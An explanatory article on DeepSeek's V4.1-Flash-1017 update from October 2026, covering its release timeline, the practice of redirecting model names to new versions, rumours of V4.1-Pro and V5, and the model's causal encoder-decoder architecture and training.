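# DeepSeek's October 2026 Model Release: V4.1-Flash and Its 1017 Update

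## What DeepSeek released in October 2026

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a large language model that takes text and images as input and writes text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 17 October 2026 on its website, in its app and through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It updates V4.1-Flash, which came out on 10 September, and the 1017 in its name is the release date.

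DeepSeek (2026) announced the update under the title *Wish-Driven Programming Made Real*. It said the new version scores higher on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), finishes tasks faster and writes shorter outputs than the September version. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), scores rose by 2.8 percentage points on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, and by 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Riley (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that DeepSeek called the release a "minor update" in the notes accompanying the downloadable model and did not say how much time or text it saves.

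"Minor" fairly describes the engineering changes. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on the open-source program vLLM, the architecture, configuration and text encoding are the same as in September. Only the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are different.

DeepSeek also described the release as a "Pareto improvement" in performance and cost. In economics, a Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off; here it means higher scores for less money per task. DeepSeek did not change its price per token of text in October, so if the outputs really are shorter, each task costs less. In the change log, DeepSeek went further and claimed a new "Pareto optimum". Caixin's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) explains that, for language models, this means nobody can find a stronger model at the same price or a lower one. The claim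 covers every competitor, and whether it holds depends on the test used. The chart in DeepSeek's announcement plots score against cost per task on one benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1. Caixin adds that Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen, StepFun and Xiaomi have recently used the same language about their own models. They could all be right, since each price can have its own optimal model, which need not be the best on the market.

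"Wish-driven programming," the phrase in the title, means that a user describes a finished product and the model builds it from scratch. To improve this, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good results. The feedback came from the model itself. The announcement shows a 3D model of the Forbidden City, a racing game that runs in a web browser and a recreation of the video game *Portal 2*. DeepSeek picked these examples and did not say how many attempts they took, so they show what the company was aiming for but not how often the model succeeds.

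On the same day, DeepSeek opened its in-house search engine to outside developers at $0.75 per 1,000 calls. The search engine is a separate product, but it is useful for software that has to look things up during a task.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, having earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. High-Flyer had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips for its own research, and it funded DeepSeek's early work, so the lab had no outside investors in its first years. DoNews' *DeepSeek*, a Chinese news site's running page on the company, has reports from April 2026 that Liang controlled 84.3% of it, and from May that it was negotiating its first funding round and that Liang had promised to keep developing open-source models. In the first quarter of 2026, DeepSeek's chatbot had about 130 million monthly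 users, the third most in China after Doubao and Qwen.

Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model, and estimated that the computing for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Within about a week the DeepSeek app topped the free chart in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed.

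Foreign coverage still tends to compare DeepSeek's releases with those of American labs. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) presents even the October update as part of a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as to Chinese rivals such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

### Some basic terms

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word like "house" is usually one token, while "houseboats" may take two or three. API customers pay by the token.

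V4.1-Flash has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, which is the most it can take into account at once. By the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word, that is enough for all of *War and Peace* and a second, shorter novel.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion of them, not counting a separate lookup memory, according to DeepSeek's launch announcement (DeepSeek, 2026).

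V4.1-Flash is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts", because using every parameter on every token would be slow and expensive. The model sends each token to 6 of its 384 experts, plus one more that handles every token. The parameters used on a given token are called active parameters, and there are about 8 billion of them when the model processes input and 16 billion when it generates output. Nobody assigns the experts a speciality. Training determines which experts each token goes to, and the division often matches no subject that a person would recognise.

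A model has open weights if its maker publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. The difference from a closed model is a bit like the difference between owning a film and streaming it: a streaming service can swap or withdraw the film, and the viewer never holds a copy. DeepSeek put the October weights on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and ModelScope under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The distinction had a practical effect on 17 October. API customers who asked for "deepseek-flash" got the new version from then on without changing anything, whereas anyone who had downloaded the September weights could keep using them. (Open weights are still less than open source in the strict sense, which would include the training data.)

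An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. For example, an agent planning a week of dinners within a budget could look up recipes, compare prices, fill an online basket, and change Thursday's meal after finding that the mince is out of stock. Programming is a major use. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, and at each step it may reread much of the same material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes an architecture that makes this repeated reading cheaper.

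The model can't open a file or place an order itself; it can only write out a request to do so. A program called the harness gives it tools, carries out its requests and returns the results. The same model can do better or worse depending on its harness. DeepSeek tuned the October update for its own harness, DeepSeek Harness, and for two Tencent products, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, but it ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Claude Code, the harness of its competitor Anthropic.

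### From the V4 Preview to the October update

DeepSeek's change log has no entries between 1 December 2025, the date of V3.2, and 24 April 2026. Six model releases followed in just under six months, five of them on or after 31 July.

| Date (2026) | Release | What it was | DeepSeek services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 Preview (V4-Pro and V4-Flash) | First public version of a new series | Chatbot, API |
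| 31 July | V4-Flash | Official version of the smaller V4 model, in public beta | API |
| 13 August | V4-Pro | Official version of the larger V4 model | Website, app, API |
| 21 August | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Experimental version that accepts images | API |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | Smallest model of a new architecture | API |
| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update of V4.1-Flash | Website, app, API |

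DeepSeek calls a model a preview when it releases it publicly before declaring it final. The V4 Preview consisted of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (13 billion active). Three months later DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash, with an emphasis on agent tasks. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) describes it as a "formal version" in "public beta", an odd combination that follows DeepSeek's own wording. The model had the same architecture and size as its preview. DeepSeek had redone only the post-training, the later phase of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. By DeepSeek's figures, this change alone put V4-Flash far ahead of the V4-Pro preview on agent benchmarks.

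The official V4-Pro came two weeks after that. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) links the release to DeepSeek's effort to regain ground against fast-moving Chinese rivals, while it was also hiring, raising money and adding computing capacity. The next release, on 21 August, was an offshoot of V4-Flash that added image understanding to the previously text-only model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026).

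V4.1-Flash differs more from V4-Flash than its version number suggests. It has a new architecture, nearly twice as many parameters, and the image understanding tested in the August experiment. DeepSeek reported better benchmark results for it than for V4-Pro, which is almost three times its size.

The October update came 37 days later. According to Caixin, the leading Chinese developers had released no new frontier model for nearly a month before it. As with the July release of V4-Flash, DeepSeek changed the weights and kept the design, but this time it was replacing an official model rather than a preview. It had updated official models before and put the date in the name, with V3-0324 in March 2025 and R1-0528 that May.

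### An update and not a preview

DeepSeek's October release was a mid-month upgrade to an existing model. DeepSeek wrote that V4.1 Flash "has been upgraded", and it had already "officially" released that model in September. One description wrongly calls the October release a late-October preview of a new model series. If the new architecture counts as a new series, that series was already five weeks old at the time of the mid-October upgrade.

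DeepSeek's release list also contains no other model that might fit the description. The next entry after 17 October is dated 13 November and says the company was opening functions of the DeepSeek app, such as web search, file reading and voice, to developers. The change log has no entries between those dates either.

The description fits the V4 launch in April much better. That launch, announced in *DeepSeek V4 Preview Release* (DeepSeek, 2026), came late in the month and opened a new series with two new models, which people could try in the chatbot the same day. DeepSeek ends the announcement by asking readers, "amid recent attention", to rely only on its official accounts for company news, so unofficial stories were evidently already a problem.

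It is unclear how the two events came to be merged, but other DeepSeek news around the end of October may have contributed. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reports that three names for a future V5 model appeared in the code of DeepSeek Harness. A Chinese report on the same discovery, 快科技's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026), treats the names as placeholders and rules out a release that month. It also complains that DeepSeek kept a version number beginning with 4 for a completely new architecture and gave a large improvement in October no new number. On the evening of 31 October, DeepSeek did release what Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026) calls a new agent architecture, but the change log lists no new model for that date.

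Yicai's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026) reports that a preview of DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents rather than a model, was released on 29 September. According to 快科技's *大的要上了 DeepSeek悄然上线新模型* (2026), DeepSeek had also been quietly testing a larger model, V4.1-Pro, for some time before the October update. The model had not appeared on DeepSeek's release list by mid-November.

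## How DeepSeek tests and replaces model versions

DeepSeek often runs a limited test, letting some users try a new version before everyone else gets it. It doesn't always announce these tests, but it announced the one for V4.1-Flash, so the steps are easy to follow.

### The two-day trial of V4.1-Flash

On 8 September 2026 DeepSeek opened the model to API customers under the name "deepseek-v4.1-flash-expires-on-0910", which would stop working on 10 September. According to 爱范儿's *DeepSeek新模型突然上线，Flash的模型，Pro的野心* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, developers only had to put this name into their existing software. They paid the same price as for V4-Flash, and each account could run 20 requests at once. The expiry date was a sign that developers should not build a product on the trial version. In December 2025 DeepSeek had similarly offered V3.2-Speciale for two weeks, at an address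 that included the closing date.

DeepSeek described the trial model as an intermediate version, so testers may not have used exactly the model it released two days later. They commented mostly on its speed. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek’s New Model Shows Significantly Improved Performance in Internal Beta Testing*, testers said it wrote graphics code six times faster than V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, the experimental model from August. Others complained that 10 yuan (about $1.49) lasted only five minutes. Both could be true of the same model, because a faster model uses more paid tokens per minute, even if it needs no more per task.

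In a questionnaire that came with the trial, DeepSeek asked whether the model could fully replace the more expensive V4-Pro. 爱范儿 took this to mean that DeepSeek wanted V4.1-Flash to be more than a successor to V4-Flash. In 爱范儿's own quick trial, the model built a good interactive picture of an instant camera in five minutes but did a middling job of imitating a desktop operating system in a web page.

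### The plan to retire V4-Pro

On 9 September, while the trial was still running, DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro in internal and external tests of performance, cost, speed and total time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash预计9月10日前后发布，性能全面超越V4 Pro* (2026). DeepSeek said it would therefore redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a new V4.1-Pro was ready.

With a redirection, a customer's software keeps working because DeepSeek's servers pass its requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1-Flash. In this case, the customer's bill would have fallen, but they would have been using a different model from the one they requested.

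DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and set the redirection for noon on 14 September, Beijing time. In an email to API customers, the company called this a postponement and invited feedback from anyone comparing the two models (posted online by lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*).

DeepSeek did not go ahead with the redirection. On the evening of 11 September, it said it would keep V4-Pro available after the 14th at the same price, in response to user demand, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). It did not say what users had objected to, but they presumably had a reason to keep paying more than three times as much for output. Companies may have adjusted their instructions and software to V4-Pro, and a new model can be better on average but worse at the specific task a company needs.

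DeepSeek did go ahead with redirecting requests for the smaller models. Since 10 September, it has sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" and "deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp" to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek calls this arrangement temporary but has given no end date.

### One name, several models

Even without a redirection, a name can lead to a new model, as "deepseek-flash" did on 17 October. DeepSeek's servers look up the version currently assigned to the name in each request, so the version can change while the name stays the same.

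The dates in DeepSeek's change log show how much the current names have already covered.

| Name in the request | What it has led to (2026) |
|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | V4-Flash preview from 24 April, official V4-Flash from 31 July, V4.1-Flash from 10 September |
| deepseek-v4-pro | V4-Pro preview from 24 April, official V4-Pro from 13 August |
| deepseek-flash | V4.1-Flash from 10 September, V4.1-Flash-1017 from 17 October |

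The practice is older than these names. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to eleven versions in succession, two of them only a week apart. Customers get improvements without any work, but they also get any new faults. The change log lists no separate API name for the September version of V4.1-Flash, so API customers apparently could not keep using it.

The model name without a date means the newest version in the API but the older version in downloads. vLLM's guide lists the September weights as "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" and the October weights as "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017".

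A version's exact release date can also be unclear. DeepSeek (2026) dates the official V4-Pro to 13 August. But 钛媒体's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版突遭撤回*, a short news item from that day, reports that DeepSeek had quietly posted the release notices the evening before and taken them down within 24 hours. The technical documents still listed the new version.

### The change users reported on 12 October

Users have learned to look for changes themselves. On 12 October, five days before DeepSeek announced V4.1-Flash-1017, some users reported that the model had already changed. DeepSeek may have been testing the update on part of its traffic. The announcement does not prove the reports were right, because DeepSeek was releasing models so often that even a mistaken report had a good chance of coming shortly before a real release.

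The usual method is to give the old and the supposedly new model the same task and compare the results. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same model can give a good answer and a bad answer to the same request. If a model builds a working web page half the time, and many users try it once before a certain date and once after, about a quarter of them will see a failure followed by a success even if nothing has changed. Those users are also the most likely to post about it. Even a real difference may not come from new weights, because DeepSeek could have changed the app's hidden instructions or how long the model reasons before it answers.

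There was a false alarm in June over the timing of V4.1-Flash. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1灰度测试* (2026) reported on 15 June that a user of the forum Linux.do thought DeepSeek's website was already running it, because the model drew a better cormorant and gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026 instead of May 2025. Other users who asked got inconsistent answers, with dates ranging from 2024 to May 2026. A model has no reliable way to look up when its training data ended, and the article acknowledged that this one may have been making the dates up.

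Even so, 快科技 thought V4.1 would probably come out within about a week, but it took twelve weeks. It remains unclear what the users were testing in June.

### The V5 names in the test code

The three V5 names that drew attention on 28 October appeared in a test in DeepSeek Harness's code. Programmers write tests to check that other code works, often with invented data.

This test checks what happens after a user signs in. DeepSeek Harness asks the company's server for a list of models. An entry on the list can include the oldest version of the program that is able to run that model. The program then decides whether to offer the model, hide it or ask the user to upgrade. 钛媒体's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* explains how each name produces a different result:

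| Name | Oldest version of the program allowed | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v5 | None given | The program does not recognise the model, hides it and returns an error if someone requests it |
| deepseek-v5-open | 0.0.1 | Every version of the program can use the model, so it appears in the list |
| deepseek-v5-next | 99.0.0-alpha.1 | The program is too old and needs an upgrade |

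The public version of the program was only at 0.2, so the programmers evidently chose version 99 to ensure that the program would always count as too old in this part of the test. The model names may well be placeholders too. TechNode noted that the test contains no specifications, benchmark results or release schedule.

钛媒体 nevertheless took the names as a sign that V5 was coming. It argued that nobody designs a release system for an unplanned model, and that the programmers could have used any name, so they must have picked V5 because DeepSeek was training it or had scheduled it.

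This is not very convincing. The system would work for any future model, including V4.1-Pro, so its existence is weak evidence for V5 in particular. "V5" is also an obvious choice for a programmer at a company selling V4 who needs a model name that the program doesn't recognize. DeepSeek probably does expect to make a V5 one day, but the test doesn't indicate when. Nor does the timing of the news reports, because a DeepSeek programmer had uploaded the names on 24 September, more than a month earlier.

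The code shows that DeepSeek could release a future model by adding it to the server's list. The model would then appear in the program without users having to install an update, so the next one may be released with even less warning than the last.

### The reported test of V4.1-Pro

In early November, users began to report a limited test of V4.1-Pro. Many based this on drawings and animations, which 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) considered poor evidence. The article gave more weight to a comparison by MaxForAI, a developer who works on LobeHub, another program for running agents. MaxForAI used LobeBench, a private set of 50 tasks, to compare the official V4-Pro from August with the model DeepSeek was now providing as V4-Pro.

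The August version passed 24 of the 50 tasks, or 48%, which put it 13th in MaxForAI's ranking. The November version passed 32, or 64%, and came first among Chinese models. Their scores were close when one success in several attempts was enough, and the gap came from tasks that a model had to complete three times in a row.

That makes the result more believable than a single good drawing, but it also makes the improvement look larger. If every task were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 78% of single attempts would succeed three times in a row on about 48% of tasks, and one that succeeded on 86% would do so on about 64%. So the 16-point jump could come from a gain of about 8 points in the success rate per attempt. Still, reliability may be what matters to someone who leaves an agent to work alone.

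Fifty tasks is also a small sample, and the significance of eight extra passes depends on how many tasks changed in each direction. If the new version passed every task the old one had passed plus eight more, luck is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it gained twelve tasks and lost four, that figure would be about 8%. The reported totals don't show which of these happened, since they fit both.

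Because the tasks are private, DeepSeek is less likely to have trained its model on them. But outsiders also can't check whether the tasks are fair or whether MaxForAI ran both versions in the same way.

快科技 concluded that the new model was probably the finished V4.1-Pro, but the scores would fit an updated V4-Pro just as well, and even a perfect test could not have shown which it was. DeepSeek had updated V4.1-Flash in the same way three weeks earlier. 快科技 also pointed to two brief service outages within a week, but acknowledged that heavy use could have contributed.

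快科技 repeated optimistic rumours that a release would come the following week, by 15 November. On 16 November DeepSeek's change log still listed neither V4.1-Pro nor V5, and their status in early December is uncertain.

### What to record when comparing results

Someone who tested "deepseek-flash" on 16 October and again on 18 October would have tested two different models. A test result should therefore come with the date and full version name, as well as the harness and reasoning setting.

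During a limited test, even the date may not identify the model version, because two people who send the same request on the same day can get different versions. For a comparison that others can repeat, it is safer to download the weights and give their full name, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017.

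## How the model processes input and output

V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, so it does about half as much computation to read a token as to write one. Most language models do the same amount for both. The difference comes from a design that DeepSeek calls a Causal Encoder-Decoder in its technical report.

### How an ordinary model handles a prompt

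Most chatbots run on a decoder-only model. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result with a feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the selected experts serve as this network. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

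For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes the values of the best matches into the current token's vector. In "Maria filled the kettle because she", the query for "she" might match the key for "Maria", which would add information about Maria to the vector for "she".

A request has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, thousands at a time. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. In a decoder-only model, every token goes through every layer in both phases.

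The upper layers process the prompt mostly to fill the KV cache, which stores keys and values for later use. With a prompt of 50,000 tokens, the model needs a prediction only after the last one, but the earlier tokens must still go through the upper layers. Layer 30, for example, computes its keys and values from the vectors that leave layer 29, and it needs those of the whole prompt while the model writes its answer.

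### Twenty layers for reading, forty for writing

The first 20 of V4.1-Flash's 40 layers are the encoder, and the last 20 are the decoder. DeepSeek's change is to compute the decoder's long-range keys and values from the encoder's output, so that most of the prompt never has to enter the decoder.

The encoder receives one vector of 5,120 numbers per token, whether the token comes from text or from an image, and processes these vectors much as an ordinary model would. It passes on the vector that each token has after layer 20. The model multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get an entry that serves the decoder as both key and value:

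C = H₂₀ × W

H₂₀ holds the encoder's output vectors, W is the learned matrix, and C holds the resulting entries. W has about 2.6 million parameters, while sending a token through the decoder instead would use roughly 8 billion.

DeepSeek's general formula allows a different W for each decoder layer, and 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, a Chinese walkthrough of the technical report, describes the model this way. In the released model, however, only the first decoder layer computes such entries, and the other 19 reuse them, according to vLLM's guide.

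When the model generates text, it sends each new token through all 40 layers. The encoder half produces an entry for the token that later tokens can refer back to, and the decoder half predicts the next token. Each decoder layer combines the current token's query with up to 512 entries selected from anywhere in the preceding text. After layer 40, the model picks a token and feeds it into layer 1, repeating the process until the answer is complete.

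Every layer also has short-range attention, which covers only the most recent 128 tokens. Each decoder layer computes the keys and values for this attention from its own input, so the first words of an answer need decoder results for the last part of the prompt. Computing these results exactly would require running 2,560 tokens through the decoder (20 layers times 128 tokens), because each layer's window reaches a little further back than that of the layer above. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 and ignores the earlier ones. It found that this approximation had a "negligible impact" on answers, and it simulated the shortcut during the later stages of training so the model could adapt to it.

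"Causal" means that a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In older encoder-decoder models, such as the original 2017 Transformer for machine translation, an input token's vector could also depend on later input tokens. That suits translation because the whole sentence is available before the output begins. But an agent's input keeps growing, and if a new test result could change earlier vectors, the model would have to rerun the encoder over the entire history at every step. With a causal encoder, the earlier vectors stay valid and the model processes only the new text. The disadvantage is that if a user pastes in a contract and then asks about the notice period, the question can't influence how the encoder represents the contract. Ordinary decoder-only models have the same limitation.

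DeepSeek took the basic idea from YOCO ("You Only Cache Once"), a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues in which the upper half of the layers shares keys and values generated by the lower half. DeepSeek's main addition, at least in the released model, is to keep short-range attention working layer by layer in the decoder. The blogger zartbot (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash: Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression*, compares the design to a recursive model, in which successive layers revise the query but reuse the same stored keys and values. zartbot also thought the model different enough from V4 to be called V5 Flash.

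### Where the parameters are

Nearly all of the 552 billion parameters are in the experts. Based on the published dimensions, each expert has about 35 million parameters, so the 384 experts in each of the 40 layers total 544 billion. An output token uses 6 experts per layer, or 240 in all, which have 8.5 billion parameters. According to the breakdown in vLLM's guide, attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses add roughly 7.4 billion, bringing the total close to DeepSeek's figure of 16 billion. An input token stops after 20 layers and uses about half as many parameters.

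The previous small model, V4-Flash, used 13 billion parameters for every token. V4.1-Flash does less computation than V4-Flash when processing input and more when generating output.

The separate lookup memory, called Engram, has another 196 billion parameters. Some combinations of words, such as "Forbidden City", mean something that the separate words don't. Engram stores information about such combinations in two tables, both in the encoder half, so the model doesn't have to work everything out in its layers. For each token, Engram converts the last two, three and four tokens into row numbers and reads those rows, 48 in total across both tables. Each row has 256 numbers, so the model reads about 12,000 of the 196 billion. This takes very little arithmetic, so Engram makes the model much larger but hardly any slower to compute.

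### The number of operations

By a common rule of thumb, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter per token. Suppose that an agent reads 50,000 new tokens of code and writes 500:

- Input: 50,000 × 8 billion × 2 = 8.0 × 10¹⁴ operations
- Output: 500 × 16 billion × 2 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations

The total is about 8.2 × 10¹⁴. If every token used 16 billion parameters, the total would be 1.6 × 10¹⁵, almost twice as much.

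The percentage saved is half of the input's share of all tokens. If 90% of the tokens are input, the design saves 45%. The table shows how much this varies. The output length in the last row comes from DeepSeek's own tests, in which the model at its highest reasoning setting wrote an average of 86,100 tokens per problem on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. The 300 tokens for the problem are an assumption.

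| Task | New input tokens | Output tokens | Operations | With 16 billion for every token | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and making a small change | 50,000 | 500 | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| Rewriting a long document | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 25% |
| Solving a very hard maths problem | 300 | 86,100 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2% |

The maths problem takes more than three times as much computation as the agent's 50,000 tokens of code, and the new design barely changes that amount for the maths problem. The reasoning a model writes before its answer counts as output, so even a one-line question can be an output-heavy task.

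The new model needs about 38% fewer operations than V4-Flash in the first row, although it has nearly twice as many parameters. In the last row it needs 23% more. The two models need the same number of operations when the output is about 1.7 times as long as the new input.

These figures leave out attention and image processing. Based on the published dimensions, comparing each token with its 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens adds roughly a tenth to them. Selecting those entries takes more computation, which grows with the length of the text. Even so, DeepSeek reports that the computation for one output token, including attention, rises by only a quarter when the context grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It counts each low-precision operation, which chips can do faster, as a fraction of a full-precision operation. DeepSeek gives no such figure for input tokens.

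### Why this suits agents

An agent's work is usually closest to the first row of the table because it reads a lot and mostly writes short requests to its tools. An agent that reads a 3,000-token file and writes a 200-token edit saves 47% by the same rule.

The saving applies only to text whose results aren't in the KV cache, since neither this model nor an ordinary one recomputes cached results. DeepSeek designed the split between encoder and decoder for new text that tools bring in and for old text whose cached results are no longer available. For the material that an agent rereads, which according to Franzen can far outweigh the new material, the size of the cache matters more than the split.

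Very short inputs don't benefit either. The decoder always processes the last 128 tokens of the prompt, so a message such as "3 tests passed" takes slightly more work than it would in an ordinary 40-layer model. The break-even point is 128 new tokens. The amount of work is tiny in either case, but an agent that exchanges many short messages with its tools will save less than half the work of processing its input.

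Waiting time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of operations. The 500 output tokens in the first example account for only 2% of the operations, but the model has to write them in sequence, so they can take longer than reading all the code. DeepSeek uses a separate method to speed up writing, in which a small extra module called DSpark drafts five tokens at once. The main model checks them in a single pass and keeps the ones it accepts. This is faster if most of the drafts are good. The operations example also leaves out the computation used on rejected drafts.

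### Evidence for the design

DeepSeek writes that the encoder-decoder split nearly halves prefill computation while "maintaining performance comparable to the baseline". To measure the effect on quality, it evidently ran something like an ablation, in which researchers train two models that differ in only one respect and compare their scores. But it doesn't publish any scores for this comparison, or say how large the models were, which tests it used or how close "comparable" is.

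This design could plausibly reduce the quality of the model's output. In an ordinary model, the upper layers can use what other upper layers computed for earlier text. If a difficult legal clause takes 30 layers to interpret, the result can be in the KV cache before the model starts its answer. In V4.1-Flash, the cached entries contain only what 20 layers have computed, and the decoder has to do the rest while it writes. Training may compensate by moving more of the interpretation into the encoder, but without published ablations, outsiders can't tell how completely it does so.

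DeepSeek says it saw no systematic loss of ability in its internal tests, but that it hasn't fully mapped the new architecture's limits. It says that in untested cases, attention might select the wrong entries, or the approximate reconstruction of short-range results might be inaccurate. Users would find either problem hard to recognise because the answer would be only slightly worse.

### How images enter the model

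A separate network, DeepSeek-ViT, divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The model then merges the vectors of each three-by-three block of squares, so one image token represents 42 by 42 pixels. A small two-layer network converts each merged vector to 5,120 numbers, the encoder's input size, and the model inserts the results into the prompt at the image's position. They then go through the same 20 encoder layers as text.

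An image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels becomes 32 by 32, or 1,024, tokens, which is the maximum according to vLLM's guide. The software scales larger images down, so a square photo 4,032 pixels wide shrinks to a third of its width, and small print may become illegible. It scales very small images up.

By the rule of two operations per parameter, the language model does about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations on a full-size image, the same as for 500 output tokens. DeepSeek gives no figure for the additional operations in DeepSeek-ViT, but the network's dimensions suggest a similar number if it uses standard attention. Image processing could be a considerable part of an agent's total computation if it keeps taking screenshots.

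Images also complicate the choice of experts. During training, DeepSeek tries to spread tokens evenly over the 384 experts in each layer by making overused experts slightly less likely to be chosen. If it counted all tokens together, an expert with too many image tokens and too few text tokens could appear to have the right number. DeepSeek therefore makes separate corrections for images and text.

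DeepSeek trained the image network in two stages before connecting it to the main model. It first taught the network to match images with their captions, using about 47 billion pairs at a resolution of at most 224 by 224 pixels. It then attached the network to a small language model, trained the two together on captions, charts and text in images at higher resolution, and discarded the small language model. DeepSeek says, without giving numbers, that higher resolution in the first stage brought notable gains at the time but contributed little to the final model.

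### Pretraining

DeepSeek's English launch announcement (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement to "new pretraining methods". Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The technical report describes several changes to pretraining but doesn't single out any of them as the new method.

Images were part of pretraining from the start, unlike in the August experiment. The pretraining data totals 45 trillion tokens, with one token of mixed image and text material for every seven tokens of pure text.

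DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with selective attention from the start, without a warm-up period of full attention. In selective attention, a token draws on a limited number of earlier entries. Training sequences were about 64,000 tokens long at first. DeepSeek extended them to a million after 34 trillion tokens, with about a quarter of pretraining left.

DeepSeek also changed how training adjusts the parameters. For the Engram tables, it replaced the widely used Adam method with one that needs less memory and, according to DeepSeek, works better. DeepSeek revised the training text too, removing machine-written material that added little new information, such as poor machine translations and the output of weaker models, and adding more recent code.

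In pretraining, the model has to predict what follows every token, so every token goes through all 40 layers. The encoder-decoder design therefore doesn't halve the computation needed for training. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token, pretraining took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many chips it used, how long pretraining took or how much it cost. It also doesn't publish the training data or show how much each change contributed.

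It did compare the new base model (the model after pretraining) with the base models of V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The table shows 5 of the 16 text benchmarks.

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
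| LongBench-V2 (questions about long texts) | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4-Pro scored higher than the new base model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, though often by a point or less, so DeepSeek is being generous when it describes the new model as "fully on par" with its predecessors. V4-Pro's lead in factual knowledge is large, as one might expect given that it has almost three times as many parameters. V4.1-Flash did better at programming, where DeepSeek had updated the data.

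The LongBench-V2 result is the most relevant to the encoder-decoder design, since the benchmark depends on reading long inputs. V4.1-Flash scored only half a point higher than V4-Flash, despite being much larger. This is weak evidence that processing input with half the layers makes the model worse at reading long inputs, because the models also differ in their training data and in how attention selects entries, and the result is for the base model only.

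### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The company says it introduced no new algorithm in this phase and attributes essentially all of the gains to more and better practice tasks. It shows that scores keep rising with further training, but it presents no experiment that separates the effect of the tasks from the effect of the amount of training.

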